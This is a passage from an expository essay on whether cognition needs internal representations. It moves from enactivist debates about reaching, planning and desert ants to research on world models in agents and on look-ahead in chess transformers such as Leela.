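where k rises with the length of the rod. The state behaves like a ball that rolls downhill and comes to rest in a valley.

1. With a very short rod, k is well below zero. The landscape has one valley, on the "no" side, and the ball rests there.
2. As the rods get longer, k rises. Once it passes about −0.385, a second valley appears on the "yes" side, but the ball stays where it is because a ridge separates the two.
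3. When k passes about 0.385, the "no" valley disappears. The ball rolls into the other one and the answer changes.
4. If the rods then get shorter, the ball stays in the "yes" valley until k falls below −0.385.

So for a rod of medium length, with k near zero, the answer is "no" in a lengthening series and "yes" in a shortening one. The system needs no record of earlier rods and no picture of a reach, because the valley it occupies reflects its recent past. Van Rooij and colleagues used a fuller model, extended from one that Tuller, Case, Ding and Kelso published in 1994. They report that participants' judgements showed dynamical effects and agreed with the model.

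This is a real alternative to the idea that people run an inner simulation, and it predicts effects of trial order that a simulation alone would not. But the problem is only mildly representation-hungry, because the rod is in the participant's hand and the object is in view, so the participant can sense nearly everything relevant to the judgement. The landscape account also assumes, without explaining why, that a longer rod raises k. The participant must somehow combine the felt length of the rod with the seen distance of the object, and a representationalist could argue that an inner model does this.

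Kiverstein and Rietveld (2018), in *Reconceiving representation-hungry cognition*, address a wider range of cases. They start from affordances, the possibilities for action that surroundings offer to someone with the right skills, such as sitting on a chair or telling the time from a watch. Affordances fit inside one another, as actions do. Someone who has to catch the 17.30 train home looks at a watch during the afternoon, leaves the office in time, locks the door and takes the usual route to the station. The train is absent until the end, but at every stage the traveller deals with something present, and the longer activity constrains the shorter ones. In their view, people deal with remote things by acting skilfully over longer stretches of time, so there is no sharp line between this and the simplest foraging.

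But the watch does not explain why the traveller leaves for that train, since a colleague with an identical watch may stay until six. Kiverstein and Rietveld would say that the traveller is in a different state of readiness to act. This is plausible, but such a state lasts all afternoon and is suited to a train the traveller cannot yet perceive, so it differs from an inner stand-in mainly in lacking content.

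Kiverstein and Rietveld's hardest case comes from the philosopher Lawrence Shapiro, who describes deliberately imagining his childhood home in New Jersey, down to the Jimi Hendrix poster on his bedroom wall. They suggest that he is pretending to look at the poster as he once did, without making the movements. An obvious objection is that he needs an inner model of the poster to guide the pretence, just as someone who cannot turn a block of wood by hand would have to turn a model of it in the mind. They reply that the relevant correspondence is between a person's states of readiness and the affordances in the world, so we need not look for a model in the head.

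That reply works better while the poster is still on the wall. When it has been gone for decades, the correspondence can survive only because Shapiro's states of readiness have kept their structure, and a structure in the head that still matches a vanished room looks very much like a structural analogue. Error is also a problem for Kiverstein and Rietveld, who give the example of someone who remembers green walls as blue. They can say that the re-enactment fails to resemble the original experience, but they also have to explain why this is a mistake and not just a different performance. They say little about abstract thought, except that children learn to notice unruly similarities through training in language, and they leave the details for later.

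Ecological psychologists have usually held that light and sound inform animals about their surroundings because laws of nature connect the two. Bruineberg, Chemero and Rietveld (2019) describe what they call general ecological information, which depends on looser regularities that hold within a way of life. In a town where the bakers open at seven, for example, a lit bakery window at six is a good guide to bread that does not exist yet, although no law of optics connects them. This strengthens Facchin's case that surroundings are informative, but it cannot help Shapiro unless something around him is connected with the house.

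### Plans that outlast the situation

Schlosser thinks planning is the most serious difficulty for anti-representationalists. Suppose someone decides in January to take a beach holiday in April. Over the following weeks she picks an island, asks for leave and books a flight, and on the day she gets up at five to catch it. Her decision guides her actions across many different situations, as well as her further decisions about how to carry it out. Schlosser considers the explanations anti-representationalists offer and finds none of them adequate.

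Affordances depend on what is around her now, which keeps changing while the plan stays the same. Re-enactment would have her repeat the deliberation she did in January, but people who get up early for a flight do not have to remind themselves why they are travelling. Habit cannot be the answer if she has never taken such a holiday before, because the arrangement is new even if each step is habitual. Saying that she has absorbed skills from her society does not help much either, because once internal, those skills must again be either representations or dispositions to behave.

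Dispositions are a more promising alternative. A man who intends to invite a friend to dinner when he next sees her may simply be disposed to say certain words when she appears. But "somewhere with beautiful beaches" does not yet specify anything to do, so Schlosser thinks no disposition could correspond to it. He responds similarly to the dynamical systems account, on which an intention might be an attractor, a condition towards which a system tends, like the valleys in the reaching example. If the system includes the woman's surroundings, these change too much to sustain the same attractor from January to April. If the system is the woman alone, the attractor will need abstract content and a structure of goals and sub-goals, so it will still be a representation.

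He claims only that representations provide the one plausible explanation available, not that an explanation without them is impossible. The weak point is his assumption that a lasting inner state must be either a representation or a disposition to perform some definite action. The woman might instead have a loose set of dispositions to linger over photographs of beaches, keep April free and turn down a cheap week in Oslo. These are vague in much the same way as her plan. But anyone who gives this explanation still has to say what makes the dispositions a set, which is hard to do without mentioning a beach holiday in April.

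Schlosser turns the same case against moderates, who think that skilled activity needs no representations but that planning does. Salay's two-system theory is roughly a moderate view. A practised typist finds the keys without thinking, but she is typing because she intends to write a letter of resignation. If intentions are representations and they guide her typing, then explaining her typing involves representations. Hubert Dreyfus tried to avoid this conclusion by saying that plans merely trigger skills. Schlosser answers that plans also adjust skilled actions while they are going on, and that even a trigger is part of the explanation. A moderate can still distinguish why she types the resignation letter from how she finds the keys, and claim only that the second needs no representations. This position is consistent, but it claims less than moderates sometimes do.

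### What produces the behaviour now

Walmsley (2017), in *Please Explain*, complains that radical enactivists have not said what produces intelligent behaviour. In the sideboard example, the woman's history explains how she came to walk in a curve, but not what is going on in her tonight that makes her do so. Biologists call the first kind of explanation ultimate and the second proximate. For example, evolution may explain why people came to feel empathy, while empathy explains why someone is helping a stranger now. The two kinds are compatible, so explaining the woman's steps by her history does not rule out that a representation is guiding them.

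He thinks many dynamical models have a different fault: they describe behaviour without explaining it. We can calculate a flagpole's height from its shadow and the position of the sun, but the shadow does not explain the height. A well-known model of finger movements describes how two index fingers, wagging in opposite patterns, suddenly fall into step as they speed up. Its inventors left open what couples the fingers, though they suggested the band of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. The same question arises for the reaching study, since a landscape with two valleys describes how judgements shift but not what in the brain gives the landscape that shape.

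Facchin replies by denying that every good explanation in cognitive science has to cite a mechanism. Kohár (2025) accepts that requirement and tries to meet it with mechanisms that are not representational. If Kohár's attempt works, Walmsley is wrong to suppose that enactivists can appeal only to learned links between stimulus and response, the approach that originally drove psychologists to representations.

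Walmsley's best evidence comes from desert ants, which wander in search of food and then run almost straight home. In an experiment that Wehner and Srinivasan published in 1981, ants walked from their nest to a feeder 20 metres away, and the researchers then moved them to a test area several hundred metres off. The ants ran directly to where the nest would have been if nobody had moved them, and began to search there. They cannot have been following signals from the nest, or they would have headed for the real one. They also cannot have been following a habit, because they had never been in that place before.

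Any explanation has to let the ant combine the distances and directions it has walked. If it covers distances s₁, s₂ and so on at angles θ₁, θ₂ and so on, measured from east, then its position relative to the nest is

east = Σ sᵢ cos θᵢ, north = Σ sᵢ sin θᵢ,

and the way home is the same distance in the opposite direction. An ant that has gone 12 metres east and 16 metres north is 20 metres from home, whatever detours it took. The sky may help it keep its bearings, but the sky holds no record of how far it has walked. Some state of the ant must change with each stretch of the journey and then steer it home.

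That makes a strong case for an inner stand-in, but a weaker case that the stand-in has content. As with the jay whose acorn has gone, the two sides can disagree about whether the displaced ant is wrong about anything. Walmsley argues that enactivists have no good reason to deny content here. They accept that the numeral "5" stands for five because of how people use it, so they should also accept that an inner state can stand for something because of how the rest of the system uses it. The comparison helps, but other speakers correct a child who uses "5" for six things, and Hutto and Myin think content depends on social practices of this sort. Nothing in the ant does what those speakers do, so Walmsley would have to show that use alone is enough for content.

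Grayot (2025) proposes redefining the domain of representation-hungry problems as truly complex cognition. Facchin objects that Clark and Toribio spent two pages defining these problems by absence and abstractness, and that Clark has used the same terms since. He adds that anti-representationalists already have accounts of some complex activities, such as pretence and mathematical thinking. Facchin's first point may settle what the 1994 paper meant, but a better definition could still be useful, especially if the old one covers ordinary eyesight and a trip across Milan. Complexity may be the wrong basis for that definition. The ant's problem is not complex by human standards, yet it is harder for anti-representationalists to explain than Benedetta's, because the ant sets off in the right direction from a place it has never seen, where nothing could have indicated which way to go.

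## Internal models, stored policies and heuristics

A desert ant looking for food keeps a running total of its movements, from which it can get the direction of its nest as long as nobody moves it. But it cannot use that total to work out what it would meet if it walked some other way. For that it would need an internal model, an inner structure that gives the consequences of possible actions and that the system uses to choose actions or make inferences. In the simplest case, the model maps a state and an action to the next state. When chance plays a part, it gives P(s′ | s, a), the probability of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s.

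Many researchers call such a structure a world model, but *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that the term is ambiguous, since people also use it for video generators and learned simulators. Others use it for any internal record of the current state, such as the positions of pieces on a board. Such a record is not an internal model in the sense used here, because it doesn't include how a move would change that state.

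### Two doors and two pieces of news

In a simple example, an agent starts in room A of a house. The left door leads to room B, which holds a reward of 2. The right door leads to room C, which is empty, and C's far door leads to room D, which holds a reward of 5. With practice, the agent learns to go right. Then D's reward drops to 0. Later, D's reward returns to 5, but C's far door now leads to an empty room, E, instead. Each time, the agent is told about the change while it is in A and has to choose a door without further practice. After either change, the agent should go left, because that earns 2 and going right earns 0.

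An agent with an internal model keeps a list of where each door leads and a list of what each room is worth. When it is told that D is worth 0, it changes one number, traces both routes again and finds 2 on the left and 0 on the right. When it is told that C's door leads to E instead of D, it updates the list of doors and gets the same answer.

An agent with a cached policy has stored only what to do, such as "in A, go right", or the value it has learned for each door, 2 for left and 5 for right. Neither entry includes D, so the news changes neither, and the agent goes right both times. It could learn from experience, but slowly. Under a common learning rule, even at the fastest setting, the first wasted trip lowers only the value of going on from C. The value of the right-hand door falls on the second trip, and the agent goes left on the third.

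A successor representation is a stored count of the visits that an agent expects to make to each room after a given choice. The value of the choice is

V = Σ M(room) × R(room),

where M is the expected number of visits and R is the reward. After going right, the agent expects one visit to C and one to D, so the value is 1 × 0 + 1 × 5 = 5. If it hears that D is worth 0, the sum becomes 0 and it goes left at once. The news about C's door doesn't help it, because the count for the right-hand door still includes a visit to D and has no record that the way to D runs through C's far door. It goes right and ends up in E.

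A heuristic is a shallow rule that uses some feature of the present input to pick a good answer. For example, the agent might take whichever door has the more worn step, because earlier visitors mostly went where the reward was. Neither change alters how the steps look, so the agent keeps taking the right-hand door.

An agent is harder to classify when its designer has compressed the results of a search into a network. Suppose the designer writes a program that traces every route through millions of different houses, then trains a network to give the program's answers from a description of each house. If the description covers only the room the agent is in, the network amounts to a cached policy. If it covers every door and reward, a well-trained network will go left after both changes, because each change alters its input.

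| What the agent has | Told that D is worth 0 | Told that C opens on E |
|---|---|---|
| Internal model | left | left |
| Cached policy | right | right |
| Successor representation | left | right |
| Heuristic about worn steps | right | right |
| Compressed search, with doors and rewards in the input | left, if well trained | left, if well trained |

Going left twice is weak evidence of a model, since an agent that always goes left would do the same. A better test would also tell the agent about changes that should make no difference, such as B's reward falling to 1 while the right-hand route is still worth 5, and about changes that make E worth 9. With enough variety, neither a simple rule nor a table of stored answers could pass. In a house of 20 rooms with two doors each, where any door may lead to any room, the table would have to cover 20⁴⁰ layouts, which is more than 10⁵², while a list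 of where the doors lead needs only 40 entries.

So success across a very wide range of changes shows that the agent has something more compact than a table. But the network that compressed a search might also pass every test. Its layers might trace the doors one after another, or they might combine thousands of shortcuts that happen to agree with the search. We can't tell which from its choices alone.

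### What a capable agent must know

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent that succeeds at a wide enough range of tasks must have information about where its actions lead. They contrast this result with Brooks's view that the world is its own best model.

The proof assumes a world with a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, at least two actions, and fixed probabilities of moving between states. The agent sees the whole state and never chooses at random. Each goal is a sequence of up to n steps in a fixed order, or a choice between such sequences. On every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best chance any agent could have, where δ is the allowed shortfall. The proof assumes nothing about the agent's inner workings or its training.

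Suppose C's far door has become unreliable, and leads to D with probability 0.7 and to E otherwise. A questioner who sees only the agent's choices can discover this probability.

1. The questioner tells the agent to try the door ten times, returning to C after each attempt. The agent must first bet on the result. It goes left to bet that it will reach D at most r times, or right to bet that it will reach D more than r times.
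2. The questioner repeats the task with r = 0, r = 1 and so on.
3. At r = 6, the chance of reaching D more than six times is about 65 per cent, so a good agent goes right.
4. At r = 7, the chance of reaching D at most seven times is about 62 per cent, so it goes left.
5. The switch at seven out of ten puts the probability near 0.7.

Imperfect agents may switch a little early or late. If p is the true probability and p̂ the questioner's estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that

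|p̂ − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

With p = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.10 for an agent that can handle goals of 50 steps, and about 0.03 for one that can handle 500. The probabilities of rare events are harder to recover. If the door opens on D only once in a hundred attempts, the bound for 50 steps is about 0.02, twice the actual probability. An agent can therefore be quite capable and still have an inaccurate model of rare events.

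The theorem does not cover short-sighted agents, which pursue only the state that immediately follows their first action. Such an agent needs to know only which door is likelier to lead to its goal. It will choose the left door whether the chances are 90 and 80 per cent or 20 and 10, and Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure could extract even a rough estimate of either number from its choices. The ten attempts at C's door work because they give the questioner a scale for measuring the probability.

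Real agents may do well on most goals but fail completely at some, which breaks the assumption about δ. Richens and colleagues tested such agents in a random world of 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, but a simplified version of the procedure still recovered the transitions with a small average error, which fell roughly as 1/√n. However, *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that when an agent is not competent across a set of goals, one can construct a false model of the world in which the same behaviour would look competent, so the behaviour no longer identifies the true model.

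### Recovering a model is not finding one

The theorem shows that the agent's choices, taken together, contain the information in a model. Richens and colleagues say it does not show that the agent uses a model, for example to plan. An agent could store only an answer to each of the questioner's bets. The questioner could still recover the 0.7 from those answers, but it would be the questioner who turned this cached policy into a model.

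The successor representation makes the same point. If the count includes the room the agent is in, anyone can recover the transitions that its usual choices produce from

T = I − M⁻¹,

where M is the table of expected visits, I is the identity matrix and T is the table of transitions. The agent in the house had such a table and still walked into E. An inner stand-in has to guide the agent's own behaviour, and information that only an outside mathematician can extract does not do that.

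*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that sometimes choose at random, provided δ is below one half, and to agents that cannot see the whole state. This version covers an even odder case, a house in which every room looks identical. The best agent there places its bet and then wanders at random, since with no time limit it will eventually make all its attempts at the door. It may succeed without being able to tell that it has. It needs the probability to bet well, but it doesn't know which room it is in. Cifuentes adds that the result fails if the goals concern what the agent observes rather than the hidden rooms.

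The theorem also concerns new goals in an unchanged world. D's loss of its reward is rather like a new goal, but C's new door changes the world. An earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt covers changes of that kind, and shows that an agent able to adapt to enough of them must have learned a causal model. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

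The conference proceedings list the 2025 paper as *General agents need world models*, and "need" is a safer verb than "contain", which suggests an item inside the agent. Richens and colleagues make a similar complaint about the good-regulator theorem of 1970, which says that every good regulator of a system must be a model of it. They object that a regulator could satisfy the theorem by doing the same thing in every state. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) moves the question from the agent's choices to its memory, and asks what that memory must retain of a history. An answer would come closer to showing that the agent has an inner stand-in.

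### Strong chess without explicit search

A chess player has to consider positions that do not exist yet, and most strong programs do so by searching through possible continuations. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how well a network could play if another program had done the searching beforehand. They took 10 million human games and used Stockfish 16, the strongest chess engine at the time, to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. They then trained a 270-million-parameter transformer to predict these 15.3 billion estimates from the board and the move.

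To play, the program runs the network once for each legal move and picks the move with the highest prediction. It never follows a line of play explicitly. Even so, it reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level there, and 2299 against other programs. It solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 puzzles that each required a sequence of correct moves, while AlphaZero, which does search, solved 95.6 per cent. The network cannot have memorised the answers, since only 1.33 per cent of the starting positions were in its training data.

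This is compressed search, as in the house example, on a large scale. Good play alone therefore doesn't show that a network searches explicitly while playing. The network may still look ahead, because, as Ruoss and colleagues suggest, a transformer with 16 layers could follow a short line of play within a single forward pass. When they varied the depth of smaller networks but kept their size the same, networks with 8 layers solved 79.5 per cent of a set of puzzles, while those with 2 layers solved 54.7 per cent. They found no further gain beyond 16 layers. The improvement with depth could equally come from more steps of look-ahead or from better pattern recognition. Jenner and colleagues looked directly for look-ahead inside the chess network Leela.

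In overwhelmingly winning positions, the program sometimes switches between different ways of winning and may even end up with a draw. This is at least partly because the training data recorded Stockfish's estimates for all forced wins as 100 per cent, so a win in three moves had the same label as a win in five. The weakness therefore doesn't by itself show that the program has no plan. Search still helps. In a tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran, one of Leela's networks scored 2418 without search, and the full Leela program scored 2858 with it.

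Later in 2024, *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, by Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero team, described a transformer designed for strength, whereas Ruoss and colleagues had aimed to copy a search. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that networks of this design beat their own at a similar size with less computation. One of these networks found a long king walk that the grandmaster Nigel Short had made famous, which Monroe and his colleagues present as long-term planning. But a good enough compressed evaluation would find the same moves, so this example doesn't show whether the network plans ahead.

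### Good routes from a bad map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers to give directions in Manhattan without showing them a map. Each training sequence contained a starting point, a destination and a list of turns, such as north, then north-east. One network was trained on shortest routes, another on shortest routes calculated with altered distances, and a third on random walks.

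The networks did very well by ordinary standards. Nearly all their turns were legal, and 97 per cent of the routes from the network trained on shortest routes were the shortest possible. But Vafa and colleagues argue that legal next moves are poor evidence of a good map. They imagine a version of Connect-4 with columns 1,000 discs deep, in which players just drop discs until the columns are full. A program that picks columns at random would make a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions without using any information about the board.

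Vafa and colleagues therefore used a stricter test. If two routes end at the same intersection and have the same destination, any continuation that is possible after one is possible after the other, so a network with a coherent map should treat them alike. On a scale from 0 to 1, the network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 and the one trained on random walks scored 0.50. The map they reconstructed from the random-walk network's directions had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. They also reconstructed a map from correct routes to which they had added random mistakes at the network's own error rate. This map was much closer to Manhattan, which suggested that occasional mistakes alone did not explain the flaws in the network's map.

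The weakness showed most clearly when Vafa and colleagues added detours, sometimes forcing a network to take the legal turn it ranked lowest. When 1 per cent of turns were detours, the network trained on shortest routes completed 66 per cent of its journeys legally. When 10 per cent were, it completed only 6 per cent. The network trained on random walks did far better, completing 93 per cent when half its turns were detours and 51 per cent when three-quarters were.

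Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, have since looked inside these networks. They conclude that the random-walk network has an accurate map after all, but sometimes fails to track its position on it. Their findings about the shortest-route networks are closer to Vafa and colleagues' conclusion.

### Five tests

Whether a network has an internal model is easier to judge by asking five narrower questions: whether the supposed model can be decoded, is used by the network, is decoupled, can be wrong, and responds to changed conditions.

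Beckmann and colleagues could read the taxi's position from the random-walk network's activations with at least 90 per cent accuracy at 99.6 per cent of intersections. For the shortest-route network, they could do so at 12.7 per cent. Vafa and colleagues' probe of that network had identified the taxi's position in 91 per cent of test examples, but an average over examples can hide poor results at many little-used intersections. Decoding also casts doubt on the two-route test. Beckmann and colleagues found the correct shared intersection in the activations for all 146 pairs of routes they examined, including the 94 on which the network failed the test. The failures came later, when the continuations reached areas that were difficult for the network.

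Researchers tested whether the network uses its representation of the taxi's position by changing that representation. At one layer, they subtracted the pattern for the taxi's actual intersection and added the pattern for an intersection one move from the destination. The network then gave the correct turn for the new intersection in 93 per cent of 200 trials. With patterns for random intersections, it did so in 8 per cent.

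Richens and colleagues warn that such evidence may be circular, because expecting an agent to behave sensibly after the change assumes that it has a causal model. The objection does not apply here, because the researchers who tested the network measured the result instead of assuming it, and the network could have failed.

Besides the map, Beckmann and colleagues found a "goal compass", a pattern that encodes the direction of the destination. Removing it left the network's turns legal but made the network much worse at reaching distant places. So the network uses the map to track its position and rule out illegal turns, and it chooses among the legal ones largely by heading towards the goal. That is closer to a heuristic than to tracing a route. The shortest-route network has a working compass but only a weak map, which may partly explain why it performs so badly when a detour takes it off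 its usual routes.

A decoupled process can run while the thing it concerns is not acting on the system. Beckmann and colleagues gave the network the pattern for an intersection where the taxi was not, followed by a move, and checked which intersection's pattern grew most. The correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6 per cent of streets and in the top five for 93.3 per cent. The network can thus map a state and an action to the next state for places away from the taxi. But the researchers supplied both the place and the move. An emulator of the kind Clark and Grush described would also run on commands that the system itself generates, and these experiments do not show the network trying out a route before taking it.

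The network seems to carry the taxi's position forward from one move to the next, much as the ant does. Its input contains every turn the taxi has taken, so it could in principle work out the position afresh each time. But erasing its record of earlier positions made the current position harder to read, while erasing the earlier moves did not.

Some of the network's mistakes also look like errors about its location. Its training journeys typically began 9 moves from the destination, but Vafa and colleagues' reconstruction used pairs typically 32 moves apart. Late in these longer journeys, the signal for the true intersection weakens and the signal for another can overtake it. The network may then give a turn that is legal at that other intersection but impossible at the true one. About a quarter of its illegal moves were of this kind. In most of the others, the position signal was too noisy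 or damaged to be described this simply. Strengthening the correct signal raised the share of journeys that stayed on real streets from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent. As with the emulator, an anti-representationalist can deny that anything was false. But the supposed error has some explanatory value, because it predicts which illegal turn the network will give and how to prevent it.

The two pieces of news in the house example tested responsiveness. A detour is a weaker test than C's new door because it moves the taxi without changing the streets. An equivalent test would be to close a street and give the network that information, but the network's input has no way to express a closure. Even the random-walk network, which has an accurate map, would presumably keep sending taxis down the closed street until someone retrained it. The chess network has the same limitation. It can respond to a position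 it was never trained on, because the board is its input, but that input can't express a change in how knights move.

Language models don't have this limitation, since their users can describe any change in words. Vafa and colleagues tested several on puzzles about where three people are sitting. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the whole arrangement. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it often gave inconsistent answers about which further clues were possible, scoring only 0.21 out of 1. That score is hard to interpret now, because the random-walk network failed a similar test even though its activations encoded the correct position.

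## Look-ahead in a chess network

A chess network that picks its move in a single forward pass is a good place to look for an internal model. The best move often depends on a position that might arise only two or three moves later, which the network does not receive as input. The current board contains enough information to work out what follows from a move, because the rules of chess are fixed, but it does not directly show, for example, that a rook will give mate two moves later. A network that uses this fact has to compute it within its own layers, because it has no search program to try moves out and cannot write down intermediate steps.

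Jenner and colleagues wanted to know whether Leela computes such facts or relies on heuristics. A network could, for example, learn to recognise and favour knight forks, which attack two pieces at once, without working out that one of the pieces will be captured.

### How Leela chooses a move

The full Leela program combines a neural network that identifies promising moves and estimates who will win with a search that explores continuations before each move. Jenner and colleagues studied the network without the search. It has 15 layers with 24 attention heads each and about 109 million parameters, and it assigns a probability to every legal move. A bot that uses a slightly smaller version, also without search, has reached ratings above 2600 on Lichess. Leela's developers trained the network to predict the results of searches guided by an earlier version, so it is another case of compressed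 search.

Each of the 64 squares has its own list of activations. The network scores a move using only the final activations at the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. *Chessformer* (2026), which describes a design of this kind built into Leela, counts the match between tokens and squares as an advantage for interpretation. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network would also store information about future moves on the squares those moves involve.

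The network's input includes, for every square, a list of the squares that some piece could reach from there in one move, so the network does not have to learn how pieces move entirely by itself. The original network also receives earlier positions from the game. Jenner and colleagues retrained it slightly so that it played equally well from the current position alone, which let them change a position without inventing earlier ones to match.

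### Choosing puzzles that need more than a glance

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move. They count each player's turn as one move, so the first move is the solver's, the second is the opponent's reply and the third is the solver's follow-up. They kept a puzzle only if

1. a much smaller network, with 390,000 parameters, gave each of the solver's moves a probability of at most 10 per cent,
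2. Leela gave each of those moves at least 50 per cent, and
3. the small network gave the opponent's reply at least 50 per cent, so that the line was more or less forced.

About 22,500 puzzles remained. The first condition removes puzzles that a small network can solve by recognising simple patterns. The second removes puzzles that Leela fails, because a researcher would not know which line to look for if Leela was following a wrong one. The experiments therefore provide little evidence on whether Leela ever represents a line that doesn't work, which would be the clearest case of an error about the future.

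For patching, they made a second version of each position by adding or removing one pawn or moving one other piece. They chose changes that made Leela abandon the winning move but hardly affected the small network's output. Differences between Leela's two runs should then come largely from abilities that the small network lacks.

### One puzzle, layer by layer

In one of the puzzles, White wins by moving a knight to g6. Black's only reply is to take the knight with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook from d4 to h4. The altered version of the position differs at h6. Jenner and colleagues copied activations from the network's run on the altered position into its run on the original, one square and one layer at a time.

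In an early layer, copying h6 had the largest effect, as expected, because the two boards differ only there. In the middle layers, copying h4 had the largest effect, even though its contents are the same on both boards and the rook does not arrive there until the third move. In the late layers, the largest effect came from copying g6, where the knight lands on the first move. The information that decides the move thus seems to pass from h6 to h4, and then to g6.

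The same sequence appeared across the whole set. Jenner and colleagues measured each effect as a fall in the log-odds of the winning move,

L = ln(p / (1 − p)),

where p is the probability that Leela gives it. In layer 10, patching the third move's target square lowered L by 1.88 on average, which would take a probability of 50 per cent down to 13. For comparison, they set aside the altered square and the target squares of the first and third moves, and found the largest effect among the other 61 squares in each puzzle. These largest effects averaged 0.55, which would take 50 per cent down to 37.

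### From the later move back to the first

If the network computes something about h4, that information has to reach g6 before it can affect the knight's move. Jenner and colleagues patched the output of every attention head in turn, and one head in layer 12 stood out. It often carries information from the third move's target square to the first move's. In 29.8 per cent of puzzles, the weight for this pair of squares was the largest of the head's 4,096 attention weights (64 × 64).

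Setting that one weight to zero lowered L by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of puzzles, enough to take a probability of 50 per cent down to 18. This is a large effect for one of the network's roughly 1.5 million attention weights. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect. In most puzzles, zeroing the one weight lowered L by less than 1.5, so in those Leela must use other routes or other ways of finding the move.

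Other heads seem to help work out what the later move would achieve. Each head's attention follows the moves of one type of piece, and Jenner and colleagues identified 22 such heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. A rook head could help find what a rook on h4 would attack, even though no rook stands there yet. They tested this idea on puzzles whose lines continue beyond the third move. In each puzzle, they stopped the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information out of the third move's target square. They left open the connection to the square the piece would come from, so the network could still consider the move itself. L fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of these puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect.

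This finding comes closest to showing an internal model, because Leela generates the later move itself from the current board. In the taxi network, Beckmann and colleagues had to supply the imagined moves.

Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe to find the third move's target square. It gives each square y the score

(U h_y) · (V h₁) + c,

where h_y is the list of activations at y, h₁ is the list at the first move's target square, and U, V and c are numbers learned in training. The square with the highest score is the probe's answer. After layer 12 the answer was correct for 92 per cent of test puzzles, while probes of a network with random weights reached only 15 per cent. Leela's training must therefore have produced most of what the probe reads. The figure applies only to the selected puzzles, where the line is forced and Leela can find every move in it. A probe would have a harder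 task in a quiet position with several reasonable plans.

### Longer lines and rival lines

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended these experiments to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the solver's third and fourth. The signals weakened with distance. Patching the fifth move's target square had a noticeable effect in most types of puzzle, and patching the seventh move's had a small effect. In the longest lines, a probe for the seventh move did only slightly better on Leela than on a random network.

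The results also depended heavily on the type of puzzle. The head in layer 12 matters most when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved and the solver then plays elsewhere, as in the puzzle with the knight on g6. When the first three moves all go to different squares, no single head matters much. The first layer 12 head is also more important in lines that end in checkmate, while another head in that layer matters more in lines that do not. Jenner and colleagues had already noticed part of this. In 83 per cent of their puzzles, compared with 47 per cent before they filtered the set, the first two moves land on the same square, usually because the solver sacrifices a piece. In the remaining puzzles, the effects they measured were generally weaker, and cutting the special route in layer 12 did less than cutting all the head's other connections.

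However, if the opponent also captures the piece that makes the third move, the head mainly carries information from the fifth move's square instead of the third's. Cruz takes this as a sign that Leela has learned a general mechanism that it can apply at different points in a line, though he reports that some types of puzzle do not fit this pattern.

Jenner and colleagues followed a single line in each puzzle, so they did not test whether Leela compares lines. Cruz tested this on puzzles where Leela gives two first moves similar odds and each move has a predictable reply and follow-up. Only about 600 of some four million puzzles qualified. Disrupting the square of a later move in one line often raised the odds of the other line's first move, as expected if Leela compares what each move leads to. But the effects were small, and one group had only 36 puzzles.

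In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) used a different method to study how a newer Leela network compares moves. They approximated its layers with many simpler units, called features, of which only a few are active at a time. They then listed the 100 features that most affected each of the network's top two moves. On average, only 7 per cent of the features on either list were on both, though two random lists would have shared just 0.17 per cent. This suggests that the network assesses the two moves largely in parallel. It may compare them only at the end, when it turns the scores into probabilities, which would be much simpler than a search that abandons one line after finding a better one.

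### Right moves that the network discards

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) repeated the main experiments on the network that Jenner and colleagues had studied. They found the same patterns on 23,601 puzzles that Leela solves, and their probe reached 90 per cent accuracy. This supports the original results, but it does not show that other chess networks work the same way.

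They also passed each layer's activations to the part of the network that scores moves, to see what Leela would play if it stopped there. In a mate in two that starts with a knight sacrifice, the network first favoured queen moves, then captures, then checks, and at layer 12 a quiet rook move. The sacrifice ranked first only at the end. This looks more like a series of increasingly sophisticated heuristics than a search that gradually favours one line more strongly.

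In other puzzles, Leela ranked the winning move first at an earlier layer but not in its final output. In one, a rook sacrifice on g4 had a probability of 88 per cent at layer 10 but only 12 per cent in the final output, below two safer rook moves. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 such puzzles. Leela still looked ahead in many of them. The probe could identify the third move in up to 79 per cent of the puzzles, and patching that move's target square had similar but smaller effects.

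Sandmann and colleagues blame the wrong moves on a learned preference for safe play. When they steered layer 13 to make the network give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 per cent of these puzzles. The training goal does not seem to be at fault, because in the same positions the search that produces Leela's training data devoted an average of 93 per cent of its effort to the correct move. So whether a network plays the right move is poor evidence of whether it looked ahead.

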